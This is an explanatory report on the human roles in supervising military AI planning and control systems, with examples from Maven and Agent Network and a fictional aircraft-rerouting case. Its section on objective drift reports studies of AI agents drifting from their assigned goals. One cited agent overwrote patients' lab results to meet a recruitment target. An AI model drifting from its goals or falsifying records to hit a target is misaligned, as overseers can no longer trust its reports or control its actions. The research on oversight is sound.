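# Human operator roles in supervising AI systems for military planning and control

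## Military planning, the AI systems used in it and the five operator roles

Staffs of officers plan military operations by gathering information for a commander, working out what the forces could do, and writing the orders. Software has done parts of this work since the 1990s. As of 2026, AI systems also propose complete plans, match units to tasks, and suggest changes while an operation is under way. People supervise these systems in five roles. They configure a system before it runs, supply the data it works from, review the plans it proposes, monitor the operation, and take over when something goes wrong.

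### From an order to an operation

Command and control (C2) is a commander's exercise of authority over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. Command means setting the aim and the limits, while control means adjusting action as events unfold. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, draw this distinction from the US definition, which they note does not specify who or what performs either function.

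A plan usually begins with an order from a higher headquarters. In the US Army, the staff then works through a fixed sequence of steps called the Military Decision-Making Process. Officers first analyse the mission by working out what the order requires, which forces and how much time they have, and what the enemy will probably do. Then they draft several candidate plans, called courses of action (COAs), so that they can compare them. They play each COA through against the enemy's probable reactions, a step they call wargaming, and recommend one. The commander chooses a COA, and the staff turns it into an order. Much of the detail is in a synchronization matrix, a chart that shows which unit does what, where and when.

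The order also includes the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state. Subordinates use it to guide their decisions when the plan no longer fits the situation. For example, a subordinate who knows that a bridge is being held to get a convoy across by noon can still act sensibly if the bridge falls at ten.

This process uses two kinds of software. A planning system proposes what forces should do, in what order and with what means. A control system tracks an operation under way and changes tasks or priorities, with or without approval. (Control here does not mean steering a single vehicle.) Speed is the usual argument for both, but it tends to conflate two rates that *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (Walsh, Menthe and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes. Operational tempo is the rate at which a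 force must plan, replan and execute. For example, it might have twelve hours to plan and another twenty-four to carry out the plan. The rate of environment change is how quickly past tactics and learning go out of date. Faster planning helps a force keep up with operational tempo but not with environment change, because a system set up for last month's conditions produces plans just as quickly as one set up for today's.

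### Kinds of planning and control system

The oldest kind of system follows rules that people wrote. CADET, the Course of Action Display and Evaluation Tool, began in 1996 at the Carnegie Group, a company in Pittsburgh, with money from the US Army and later from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A brigade staff entered its own units and the enemy's, a digital map, and the main activities of a course of action. CADET broke each activity into smaller tasks, using stored models of what each class of task involves. After adding a task, it applied rules for the enemy's probable reaction and the friendly counter-move, picked a route, assigned a unit and a time, and estimated losses, fuel and ammunition. If it estimated that a unit would run low on fuel, it added a refuelling task. CADET then produced a completed synchronization matrix, which the staff could edit.

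CADET's developers tested it on five scenarios from earlier US Army exercises, where teams of four or five officers had typically spent about 16 person-hours on each matrix. A retired officer used CADET to produce matrices for the same scenarios. Each took less than two minutes of computing and about 20 minutes of checking and light editing, so nearly all the remaining human work was review. Nine serving officers then graded both sets without knowing how each matrix had been produced, and the average grades were statistically indistinguishable. The trial was small, with one editor and five scenarios, and it didn't test how well the plans would work in battle.

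Optimisers are closely related to rule-based planners. If twelve aircraft must each go to one of three bases, there are 531,441 ways to assign them. An optimiser gives every pairing of aircraft and base a variable, which is 1 if the aircraft goes there and 0 if it does not. It then searches for the assignment with the highest total value that stays within the limits on fuel and parking. A mixed integer program does this thoroughly and, given enough time, can prove that no better answer exists. A greedy heuristic makes the best single assignment, then the next best, and never revises earlier choices. It is fast, but it may fill the nearest base with aircraft that could have flown further, leaving an aircraft that is low on fuel with nowhere to land. Walsh and colleagues compared the two methods on master air attack planning, which matches aircraft to missions, by how close each came to the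 best plan and how long it took. With either method, a person sees an allocation and a score. The allocation obeys every limit in the program but ignores anything that nobody entered as a value or a limit.

A machine-learning classifier has the narrower task of labelling new examples after engineers have trained it on labelled ones. It might label an image as showing a crater, or a radar track as a transport aircraft. It gives a person the label, often with a score but usually without a reason. In one of their case studies, Walsh and colleagues combined target recognition with sensor steering. They trained the software in the strategy game StarCraft II, with a simulated observing platform and patrolling targets, and compared training under ideal and noisy sensor conditions. A commander may never see the classifier itself, because its label can arrive as a symbol on the map that people and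 planning software use as their starting point.

Language-model planners take an order in ordinary prose, along with any reports the staff attaches, and write a COA in ordinary prose, so the staff does not have to enter units and tasks into forms. Unlike an optimiser, which cannot return a plan that breaks a limit in its program, a language model can write a fluent plan in which the fuel figures do not add up. The same request may also yield different plans on different runs. Richard and colleagues note from earlier experiments that this can happen even under settings that users expect to be deterministic.

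The extent of this weakness is disputed. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports an argument by Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, that a language model performs a limited number of operations for each token (a word or piece of a word), so it must end up making things up on a task that needs more computation. The argument applies to a model that works alone, but largely not to a planner that passes the arithmetic to an optimiser and writes up the result. The weak point in that arrangement is the hand-over, where someone has to check that the optimiser solved the problem in the order.

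An agentic system pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own sources, tools and subtasks. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical one for campaign planning. It receives an objective, keeps its planning history between sessions, and changes its priorities when the weather or the enemy's position changes, without waiting for direction. It assigns parts of the problem to subagents that separately model supplies, strikes and intelligence collection, and a coordinating program merges their answers into a COA. The merged plan can be wrong even when each answer is valid, for example if the supply and strike plans put the same units in different places. Staff officers who coordinate such plans themselves check them against each other as they talk, and this check is lost when software does the coordinating. The system is a thought experiment based on the properties of agents, and no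 trial was run. In it, the person supervising the system faces a new problem because they receive a finished option and can see the sources, subtasks and compromises behind it only if someone has built a display for them.

### Systems in service in 2026

Fielded products mix these kinds. The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, is a platform that runs many AI applications. American regional commands were already using it heavily to share and analyse planning data when NATO's operational headquarters adopted it in April 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). The Joint Warfare Centre (2025), the NATO body in Norway that directs alliance exercises, described Maven as NATO's first AI-enabled warfighting C2 system.

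NATO's version of the Maven Smart System reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, and the alliance's military headquarters announced this on 30 June (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). According to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), the platform connects C2 systems across the alliance and accepts any AI model, including models from the French company Mistral and from Meta. NATO's security board has accredited it for the classified network. In the exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026, it automated event scripting and the opposing force's responses.

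Access to Maven has spread faster than the habit of using it. The US Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). By the end of November, everyone in NATO's Allied Command Operations could use it. Colonel Arnel David, who runs the NATO rollout, told Forces News in *Melting the frozen middle* that generals and admirals had accepted the system, but that his own peers were reluctant and would rather stay with PowerPoint.

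Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, is an agentic system. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. Three regional commands, for the Pacific, Europe and the south of the Americas, are partners in the project. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads it, describes its scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it, so the system covers both planning and control.

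The Department of War also states that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Even if this is always true, a commander who picks one of three options does so after software has already excluded the others. Richard and colleagues make a related point about agents that choose their own sources. Those sources determine what a commander can reason from, so some authority to decide shifts to the software without anyone ordering it. It is also unclear whether the Pentagon can keep track of its agents. An intelligence security official there, who is not part of the programme, told Defense One that offices across the department were starting to deploy agents and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

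### What the software does and what people do

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed describing a machine's part in a job by four functions, which are acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. CADET took its information from officers and other computers and worked out the details of a plan after people had chosen its outline, but it did not carry out any actions. A target classifier analyses information. According to the official account, Agent Network acquires and analyses information and drafts the options, and commanders choose and carry out the action.

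The four functions describe the machine's part of the work. Sheridan had already described the human's part as a cycle, based on the study of autopilots, industrial robots and similar systems. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) set out its five stages in *The Work Behind Delegation*. In the first, planning, the supervisor learns what the process and the machine can do and sets the goals, constraints and strategy. In the second, teaching, the supervisor turns these into instructions for the machine. In the third, monitoring, the supervisor watches the machine run and judges whether it is on course. If it is not, the supervisor moves to the fourth stage, intervening, and either revises the instructions, which leads back to teaching, or takes more direct control. In the fifth, learning, the supervisor draws lessons from the finished job and uses them in the next round of planning.

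Sheridan's machines mostly followed instructions. To find out whether his cycle still applies when the machine works out its own way to the goal, Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced software developers supervise AI coding agents on tasks of about 40 minutes and had them draw their own workflows. Much of the cycle still applied, with three changes. Planning now included the first round of teaching, because the developer's written plan also served as the agent's instructions. Some developers did other work or watched YouTube while the agent ran, so the researchers made waiting a separate stage. Reviewing the finished work, which Sheridan counts as part of monitoring, also became a separate stage.

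The researchers also coded discussions on developer forums. Of the 1,114 excerpts they tagged, 366 concerned review and 73 concerned monitoring. These counts measure what developers write about, which may differ from how they spend their time. Developers also differ from military planners in that they face no enemy and can often undo a mistake. But software development and a military headquarters are fairly similar in that review is separate from monitoring. A change to a program usually has no effect until someone releases it, and a plan has no effect until someone issues the order. In both cases, a person can examine the complete proposal beforehand, which is different work from watching events.

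### The five roles

The configurer sets a system's goals, constraints, thresholds and permissions before it runs. The data supplier provides, checks and updates the information the system uses. The reviewer examines a proposed plan and accepts, changes or rejects it before anyone carries it out. The monitor watches the system and the operation during execution for signs that someone needs to intervene. The fifth role belongs to whoever takes over, which means stopping, overriding or replacing a system's action during execution.

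These roles do not correspond one-to-one with posts. In a small headquarters, one officer may review a plan and monitor it an hour later, and in a large one, twenty people may supply data to the same system.

Sheridan's cycle covers three of the five roles reasonably well. The configurer plans and teaches, although in an armed force a commander sets the aim and the configurer has to translate it. The monitor handles monitoring, and the person who takes over handles intervening. Sheridan's use of "intervening" also includes revising the instructions, which amounts to configuring in the middle of an operation. None of the five roles is responsible for learning, and its results appear mainly as new settings and corrected data.

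The other two roles have no stage of their own. The reviewer's work is part of the monitoring stage, and the coding study had to separate it out. The data supplier's work is missing, perhaps because an autopilot gets its altitude directly from an altimeter. A planning system depends on people for much of its data. Someone reports whether a base has fuel, whether a bridge will bear a tank or whether a battalion has slept, and someone else types in the information.

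The roles also make different demands. A reviewer can in principle ask for more time but risks automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. The monitor and the person who takes over depend on situation awareness, the ability to perceive what is happening, understand what it means and project what comes next. People who only watch find this awareness hard to maintain. According to Richard and colleagues, effective supervision also requires a usable mental model of the system, the authority and time to intervene, and no more things to watch than one person can manage.

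### A case: aircraft without a base

In an experiment in autumn 2025, the US Air Force gave officers and AI tools the same planning problems. One problem was to reroute aircraft after damage to their home base (Breaking Defense, 2026). The machine-generated courses of action (COAs) in that series of experiments took account of risk, fuel, time, routes and force packaging (which aircraft fly together), according to the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The following fictional case uses the same rerouting problem.

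Twelve fighters are in the air when missiles crater the runway at their home base. They could land at three other bases, B, C and D.

Weeks ago, the configurer set the system's goals and limits. The first goal is to land every aircraft safely, and the second is to get as many as possible ready to fly again soon. Every aircraft must land with at least 30 minutes of fuel, and no base may take more than six aircraft. The system may change the landing order or the runway at a base by itself, but it needs an officer's approval to change the base. A low-fuel alert sounds when an aircraft has 45 minutes of fuel left.

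The data supplier keeps the record of each base's condition. He phones B and C, hears that their main runways are open, and updates both entries. The record for C also lists a second, shorter runway, which a repair crew closed that morning. He does not ask about it, because nobody expects to need it.

Six minutes after the strike, the reviewer has three courses of action to choose from. The system's top-ranked option has the shortest flights and respects every limit. It sends six aircraft to B and six to C. However, the commander's intent is to keep a continuous patrol over a strait until midnight. The four aircraft due to relieve that patrol are among the six going to C, which has none of the missiles they carry. None of the system's settings covers the patrol. The reviewer swaps those four aircraft with four bound for B, has the system recalculate the fuel, and approves the revised plan.

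At 14:31 the second aircraft to land at C bursts a tyre and blocks the main runway. Within a minute the system moves the remaining four aircraft to the second runway, as it is permitted to, and its timeline shows them on the ground by 14:45. The tower refuses to let them land, and they begin to circle. Each had 52 minutes of fuel at 14:31. Base D is 12 minutes away and they must keep a 30-minute reserve, so they must turn towards it by 14:41, when they will have 42 minutes left. The intervention window, which is the time between the first detectable sign of a fault and the last moment at which a person can prevent its effect, is therefore ten minutes. The low-fuel alert will sound at 14:38, seven minutes into the window.

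The timeline shows four aircraft about to land, but the monitor also has the radar picture open, and at 14:34 she notices that they are flying in circles (perceiving). She calls the tower and learns that both runways are closed (understanding), then works out how long the fuel will last (projecting). She has no authority to divert the aircraft, but the senior duty officer does, and at 14:36 he orders all four to D, where they will land with 35 minutes of fuel. He also suspends the system's permission to assign runways to these aircraft. Otherwise, the record would still show an open runway at C, and the system could keep issuing landing slots there while the pilots flew to D.

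Afterwards, the data supplier corrects the entry for C, and the configurer sets the fuel alert according to the distance to the nearest open base instead of a fixed number of minutes.

### In the loop, on the loop

The two main terms for human supervision are "in the loop" and "on the loop". A person is in the loop if the system must wait for that person's consent before it acts, and on the loop if the system acts by itself and the person can stop it. Both terms describe who releases an action and little else.

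In the fictional case, the labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" do not cover the configurer, whose 45-minute alert would have used up most of the intervention window, or the data supplier, whose stale entry sent four aircraft to a closed runway. The monitor and the duty officer were both "on the loop", but the monitor could see the problem without being able to act on it, while the duty officer could act but had not seen it. The system fits neither label, because people were in the loop for the choice of base and on the loop for the choice of runway, in the same operation and on the same screen.

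Operators who are "in the loop" also give decisions very different amounts of thought. The reviewer had a few minutes to consider three plans, and he found something the software had no means of finding. Richard and colleagues imagine another officer, who approves changes to the tasks of units across a whole theatre as a system generates them. The system's output determines how many changes the officer must review, and the officer has the least time for each when the fighting is heaviest. Approval becomes routine, and once the officer approves nearly everything, the system in effect makes the decisions, even though a person remains in the loop. Richard and colleagues conclude that oversight can't be judged simply present or absent by whether a person is nominally there, and they suggest counting how often operators reject a recommendation and recording why. People also dispute which of these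 arrangements amount to what lawyers and diplomats call meaningful human control. Telling the arrangements apart requires examining each role separately.

| Role | Moment | Question | Power | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configurer | Before the system runs | What should the system pursue, and within which limits? | Sets goals, constraints, thresholds and permissions | Settings that match the written order and miss the intent, or alerts that come too late to use |
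| Data supplier | Before and during the operation | Is the information true, and is it still true? | Adds, corrects, dates or withdraws information | An old entry that looks current |
| Reviewer | After the proposal, before execution | Does this plan serve the commander's intent, and can the forces carry it out? | Accepts, changes or rejects the plan | Approval without a search for evidence |
| Monitor | During execution | Is the operation still going the way the plan assumes? | Investigates and raises the alarm | Watching the system's display and missing the events behind it |
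| Person who takes over | During execution, inside the intervention window | What has to stop, and what should replace it? | Stops, overrides or replaces the system's action | Acting too late, or leaving the system at work against the new order |

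## Configuring the system: goals, limits and permissions

Configuring a system differs from both developing it and ordering it to act. In the fictional case of the twelve fighters, the developers wrote software, before delivery, that can apply a fuel reserve of any size. The configurer chose the 30-minute reserve. On the day, the duty officer ordered four aircraft to base D.

These jobs overlap in practice. A developer who sets a default value configures the system for every user who doesn't change it. An officer who enters a new priority into a planning system during a battle is also configuring it, even if he thinks he is just giving an order. An order covers one action, such as diverting four aircraft, whereas a setting applies to every later case that fits it, including cases nobody foresaw.

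As van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues explain in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), a person who decides beforehand has more time to think but knows less about the circumstances. In one of their examples, a person forbids a surveillance drone to fly low over civilians, and the drone follows the rule without further instruction. The rule protects civilians' privacy, but the person who set it could not know that a thorough search of the street might matter more that day.

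The same researchers had eight soldiers walk on a treadmill through a virtual-reality rescue mission with robots. Several said human control was important but shouldn't require them to approve many of the robots' activities. The researchers took this as a reason to settle more in advance. Some proposals would place human control mainly at the configuration stage.

### Objectives and their weights

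A planning system that ranks COAs needs a definition of "better". In a staff, the commander provides this definition. In Marine Corps University's *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, a training lesson, the commander names the criteria, including tempo, risk, logistics, political considerations and friendly casualties, before the wargame begins. Software also needs a number for each criterion and a weight for how much it counts.

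Suppose a convoy has two possible routes. Plan A takes 40 minutes and has a 0.10 probability of losing a vehicle, while Plan B takes 60 minutes and has a 0.04 probability. Minutes and probabilities can't be added, so the configurer divides each time by the longest time (60) and each risk by the highest risk (0.10). If the weight on time is *w*, each plan's score is *w* × time/60 + (1 − *w*) × risk/0.10, and a lower score is better.

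| Plan | Time ÷ 60 | Risk ÷ 0.10 | Score with 0.7 on time, 0.3 on risk | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 1.00 | **0.77** | 0.83 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.82 | **0.70** |

Plan A wins with the first pair of weights and plan B with the second. The two scores are equal at a time weight of 9/14, or about 0.64. Few commanders could say whether time deserves a weight of 0.6 or 0.7, but they can judge the trade-off between time and risk that the weights imply. The system treats one percentage point of risk as equivalent to about 2.6 minutes with a time weight of 0.7, and to six minutes with equal weights. Plan B takes 20 minutes longer than plan A and lowers the risk by six points, which is about 3.3 minutes a point, so the configurer can ask the commander whether lowering the risk by one point is worth that much delay.

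The divisors matter as much as the weights. Suppose the staff adds a plan C that takes 50 minutes at a risk of 0.20. Nobody would choose it, because it is both slower and riskier than A. But it is now the riskiest plan, so the software divides every risk by 0.20. With equal weights, A now scores 0.58 and B scores 0.60, so A wins, although it lost to B before C was added. This could easily happen in a real headquarters. Brender (2025), in *Risk-Decision Methodology*, writes from his experience of teaching US Army planning that staffs often produce the plan the commander wants and two throwaways. If the software scales by the worst plan on the list, a throwaway can change which plan wins. Fixed divisors, such as the longest delay and the highest risk the commander would accept, prevent this.

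Brender's method ranks plans by how much they reduce the main risks. Risks to the mission always get more weight than risks to the force, but the planner decides how much more. He also tells planners to leave out things they can't count, such as public sentiment or the enemy's resolve, because combat affects them only indirectly. A ranked list on a screen doesn't show that these were left out, whereas an officer who ranked the plans on a whiteboard would probably remember.

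Schropfer, an Army captain writing in *Army Chemical Review*, calls improper weighting a common mistake that produces incorrect results. The person configuring the system can test how much a ranking depends on the weights by varying them and seeing at which weights the top-ranked option changes. An early decision aid for division commanders, which ran on an IBM 5100 desktop computer from the 1970s, included such a test.

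### Constraints

If civilian harm is only a weighted term in the score, a large enough saving in time can outweigh it. Limits that no advantage should outweigh therefore have to be hard constraints. Examples are a no-strike list, which names places a force may not attack, and rules of engagement, a command's orders on when and how its troops may use force.

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes constraints as statements of what must not happen, and notes that satisfying one makes it mathematically certain that the system will never reach a particular state. That certainty covers only what the system has on record. A no-strike list blocks a plan that targets a listed hospital's coordinates, but it does not protect a hospital too new to be listed or one that a crew mistakes for something else. In a 2015 airstrike in Kunduz, Afghanistan, US forces mistook a Doctors Without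 Borders hospital for a Taliban target and killed 42 people, having struck without positively identifying the target (Madison, McDowell and colleagues, 2025).

The law of war requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep expected civilian harm in proportion to the military advantage. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* calls both requirements fundamentally difficult to assess, and therefore difficult to turn into constraints. A configurer can still set a trigger to find plans that need a judgement about proportionality, for example by sending every plan with any expected civilian casualties to a lawyer. The lawyer and the commander then make that judgement.

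Constraints can also rule out every plan. If missiles had closed B and C as well, twelve fighters would have had one base left, with a limit of six aircraft. An optimiser that treats both the base limit and the fuel reserve as absolute would then return no plan when one was urgently needed. The configurer has to decide beforehand which limit to relax first and who may relax it. In this case it should be the base limit, because overcrowding a base is better than letting aircraft run out of fuel.

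### Thresholds and permissions

A confidence threshold is the score above which a system accepts a classifier's label. Suppose a classifier examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers and the rest are trucks. With a low threshold, it flags 18 launchers and 49 trucks. With a high one, it flags 14 launchers and five trucks. The low threshold suits a system that sends a drone for a closer look, because the drone will find most of the launchers and a wasted flight does little harm. Even the high threshold is poor for a list of proposed targets, because five of the 19 entries would be trucks.

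A threshold that works in one place may fail in another. If only two of the 1,000 vehicles are launchers, the high threshold will still flag about five trucks, and most of its flags will be wrong. The configurer also has to check how often labels with a score of 0.9 were correct on data that resemble the current operation, because that score does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of being right.

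Permissions determine which data and tools a system may use, and which actions need approval. Richard and colleagues warn that an agentic system exercises whatever authority its tools make possible, whether or not a commander granted it. For example, a planning system that can only write drafts cannot send orders, but it can once someone connects it to the messaging system to circulate those drafts.

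Permissions that name a type of action are often too broad. In an example from Richard and colleagues, a system proposes two changes. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other, an hour before the main attack, takes away the unit screening it. A permission to "reassign units" covers both. The configurer needs to base the permission on an action's consequences, for example by requiring approval for any change to a unit that supports the main attack.

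The gravest actions may need more than one approval. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes turning rules of engagement, targeting directives and the commander's intent into clauses that a legal officer reviews and software executes. For some classes of engagement, each designated officer would have a separately administered check, and the system could use force only if every check allowed it, so a single compromised component could not authorise an attack. However, the checks would run at the system's speed, so they would have to apply judgements that the officers had made earlier. An error in a target record that all the checks used would also pass every one of them.

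### Turning intent into settings

The commander's intent is harder to configure than a fuel reserve because people need it most when events depart from the plan. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses Australian doctrine, which expects a statement of intent to give the commander's purpose, method and end state. Mission command is the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving them to work out how. The paper also reproduces an assessment of the principles of this approach that machines can meet. The answer is "yes" for accepting risk, "no" for mutual trust and "yes and no" for intent. Intent can set bounds on what a machine does, but in the confusion of battle it may be unclear how those bounds apply.

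Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, is more confident. As a hobby, he runs dozens of AI agents to buy underpriced computer hardware before scalpers do. He reports that the agents can receive intent, although he at first failed to convey it. His experience suggests that agents can follow a stated purpose in a narrow task. But a bad purchase only loses him some money, and he doesn't face an enemy who attacks his agents or jams their communications.

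According to *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), text analysis software can extract the higher commander's intent and the specified tasks from an order, because the order usually states both. Other tasks have to be inferred. For example, an order to cross a river by dawn may not mention the minefield on the approach road, and someone has to work out that engineers must clear it first.

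*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a commander's intent into a complete plan. One language-model agent explores routes, another assesses the situation and a third coordinates the vehicles and weapons, while a validator checks hard constraints. The plan is then tested in a simulator against an opponent that predicts where the most important units will go. Compared with a language model that planned in a single step, the system improved mission success by 19.4% and cut operational cost by 41.7%. The researchers scored plans on mission success, cost and deviation from the planned path, so the results show how well the plans serve the commander's purpose only as far as those three measures capture it.

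A score can easily leave out the purpose of a mission. Suppose the unit is holding a bridge so that a convoy can cross by noon, and the configurer scores each plan by how many minutes the unit holds it. If the convoy is across by ten, the system still earns points for two more hours of fighting. If the bridge falls at ten, a plan to send the convoy to a ford earns nothing. Counting the vehicles that cross by noon would be better, although this score ignores their condition on arrival.

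A prompt can include the full purpose of a task, such as "so that the convoy can cross", which may lead a language model to look for a ford. But this wording doesn't specify how many casualties are acceptable, and the model may settle that differently from one run to the next. Even carefully drafted rules leave room for interpretation. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) discusses an attempt to prove that an autonomous aircraft's control system follows Britain's Rules of the Air, which run to some 15,000 words. Some passages can be read in several ways, and formalising all the rules would not be feasible. Operation orders are probably more ambiguous, since a few tired people usually write them in one night.

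People misread intent too. In an experiment with four US Army battalions, 16 company commanders each received two reports of unexpected events and said how they would respond. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of the 32 responses matched their intent. After the researcher excluded matches that were accidental or not really matches, 11 remained.

Armies try to catch such misunderstandings before an operation. In a confirmation briefing, as Madison and colleagues describe it, subordinates restate the mission and the intent in their own words. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they will carry out their part. A configurer can also ask a language model to restate the intent, but a fluent restatement is weak evidence of how the model will act. The battalion experiment suggests that a better check is to give the system several reports of things going wrong, such as a fallen bridge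 or an early convoy, and have the commander compare its plans with what he would have wanted.

### Objective drift

An agentic system should change its priorities when the situation changes, so a change made for a bad reason is hard to notice. Richard and colleagues call this problem "initiative or insubordination". Suppose a system moves engineers from a northern road to a southern bridge. The change is sound if the system received a report that the enemy is about to attack the bridge. But it may instead have misread "keep the corps supplied" as "shorten the supply route" and be pursuing the wrong goal, which is called objective drift. The screen shows the same movement in both cases. Lower headquarters then change their own units' tasks to match, so a misreading can spread before anyone checks it against the commander's intent. Richard and colleagues found several proposed measures of goal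 drift but no standard one.

Experiments outside the military have shown that AI agents can drift from their assigned goals. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested agents that had one assigned goal, such as minimising emissions, but spent a period pursuing another, such as making a profit. All the agents drifted more after spending longer on the second goal, and adversarial pressure also made them drift. A strong statement of the original goal significantly reduced drift. Military campaigns include many periods spent on intermediate goals. For example, a system may spend weeks building up fuel for an advance, and could start to give the stockpile more weight in its plans than the advance.

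A numerical target can also lead an agent to break its constraints. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 40 civilian tasks in which an honest result would miss the target. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. The agent declared the other 25 patients' laboratory results to be data entry errors and overwrote them. The models' violation rates ranged from 0% to 62.8% of runs, and most models broke their constraints in at least a quarter of runs.

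Each task came in two versions, one that demanded the result and one that only described it as desirable. Three of the 12 models broke the rules more often with the softer wording, so a configurer can't rely on gentle phrasing to prevent violations. Permissions are a better safeguard. The agent in the clinical trial could falsify the records because it had write access to them, and read-only access would have prevented this. Li and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt the models, so the rates do not predict how often such violations would occur in a headquarters. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, and newer models have replaced several of those tested.

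### Mission envelopes and executable constraints

Richard and colleagues propose trusting a system only within a mission envelope, a declared role and set of conditions. They take the idea from automated driving, where a manufacturer states the weather, road types and speeds it designed a car for, then tests a sample of situations within those limits. Some weapons already have similar restrictions. Goalkeeper, a naval gun system that shoots down missiles, can fire autonomously, but crews use this mode only in open water against fast incoming missiles. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that targets are clearly identifiable in these conditions and falling debris does less harm.

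A planning system's envelope is harder to define than a car's, because a car maker can list road types but nobody can list everything that may happen in a campaign. An enemy can also study the system to find out which conditions it wasn't tested in. If the system is reliable only while supply reports are recent, for example, the enemy has a reason to jam the reports. Someone also has to notice when the operation has left the envelope. This is harder than checking on a chart that a ship is in open water, because no chart shows changes such as civilians moving into a district since morning.

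The other main remedy is an executable constraint, a rule that a separate program checks after the model has chosen an action and before any tool carries it out. If the rule forbids units from leaving their sector without approval, the program blocks any unapproved order to do so. Developers can verify the policy before deployment, so the program needs only a quick comparison for each action. Another approach, which Richard and colleagues call a behavioural contract, guarantees a minimum probability of compliance, because a language model's behaviour varies from run to run. At 99.9% compliance per action, a system that takes 2,000 actions a day could break the rule an average of twice a day.

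The checking program can apply only rules that someone has written precisely. "No unit leaves its sector" can be written that way, but "protect the main attack" is too vague to prove anything about. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend the method for the boundaries of the envelope, not for the mission goal. The method also does little to detect drift. Moving engineers to the southern bridge may be permitted, in which case the program will allow it whether the reason is good or bad. Executable constraints limit the damage a drifting system can do, but someone still has to check why the engineers are being moved.

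Approval rules must also cover cases where an action needs an officer's consent but the enemy has cut the radio link. The configurer must decide in advance whether the system then waits, falls back on a safe default or proceeds. Waiting is a reasonable default for a strike, but an aircraft short of fuel could crash if it waits.

### What a configurer must know

The configurer has to know the mission well enough to notice what the settings leave out, such as the patrol over the strait in the case of the twelve fighters. They must also know which laws and rules of engagement apply and which questions to take to a lawyer. Nichols argues that an agent can't be held accountable for what it does, so commanders must take responsibility for every authority and every risk. If so, commanders need to see the settings in a form they can judge, such as minutes of delay per point of risk, before accepting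 responsibility for them.

The person configuring the system has to know how changing each setting alters the plans, and the practical way to learn this is to run old problems under different settings. The effect can be large. In the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment, an adjustment would have raised the share of valid machine-made plans from 70% to over 90%.

Finally, the configurer must know where and on what the system was tested. Success at a hard task doesn't guarantee success at an easier one. Nichols cites test records in which Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Test results also go out of date. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent with a lasting memory can behave differently after weeks of use, while its version number stays the same and nothing prompts a new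 test. A configurer can set an expiry date for the test results, and have them expire sooner if someone connects a new tool or moves the system to another theatre.

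## Supplying and maintaining the data

The configurer enters the commander's requirements as settings, such as "no plan may strike a hospital", while the data supplier provides facts, such as "the building at this grid reference is a hospital". Some rules need both roles. For example, the configurer decides how old a target record may be before the system rejects it, but the data supplier has to provide the date on which somebody last looked at the target.

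Mistakes in configuration also tend to be easier to notice than mistakes in data. A bad weight affects every plan that a system ranks, so a configurer who tests the system on old problems has a fair chance of noticing it, whereas a false entry affects only the plans that use it. In the fictional case of the twelve fighters, the data wrongly listed the second runway at base C as open, but the error did no harm until a tyre burst on the first runway.

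Data suppliers are intelligence analysts, supply clerks, weather officers and drone crews. Few would describe their job as supervising AI, and many never see the plans that depend on their entries.

### From report to record

The work begins with collecting reports and chasing the ones that haven't arrived. The supplier then has to put them into a common format. If one base reports 20,000 pounds of jet fuel and another reports 20,000 litres, a planning system that stores both as bare numbers will treat the bases as equal, although the second has about three quarters more fuel. Empty fields are just as risky, because some programs read a blank as zero and others fill it with the last known figure, so the supplier needs a way to enter "unknown". Preparing the data can take a lot of work. One team in the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment reformatted the whole briefing package before the test.

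Each entry needs a source and two dates: the date someone observed the fact and the date someone entered it. If a patrol sees an intact bridge on Monday and a clerk enters the report on Thursday, a system that keeps only the entry date will show the three-day-old observation as current.

NATO forces have long graded reports with a letter and a number to mark uncertainty. The letter, from A to F, rates the source's reliability, and the number, from 1 to 6, rates the information's credibility. The two are separate because a reliable source can pass on a bad rumour. The grades lose much of their value if software shows a report graded C3 ("fairly reliable" and "possibly true") with the same map symbol as one graded A1.

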